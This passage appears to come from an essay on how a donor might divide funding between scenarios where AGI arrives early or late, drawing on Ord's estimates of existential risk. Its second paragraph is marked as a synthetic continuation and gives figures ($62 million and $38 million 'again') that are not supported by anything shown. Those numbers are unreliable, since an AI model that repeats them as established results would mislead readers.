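The probability is 20% in every row. The last row could describe population decline, if it would delay progress or make civilisation more fragile without usually ending it. Its weight would be well above zero, but it would get no money until spending on the early case had doubled from $400 million to $800 million.

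The donor should also distinguish between AGI arriving late and never arriving. Ord's figures imply that humanity can expect only about 14 more centuries if AGI never comes and nothing else ends the danger, so much less is at stake. If half of the donor's 20% belongs to such worlds, the late case has only half its apparent value, and the right division is again $62 million and $38 million. Money for the late case should then go mainly to problems that could stop humanity from ever reaching AGI, or that could leave AGI in worse hands when it arrives.
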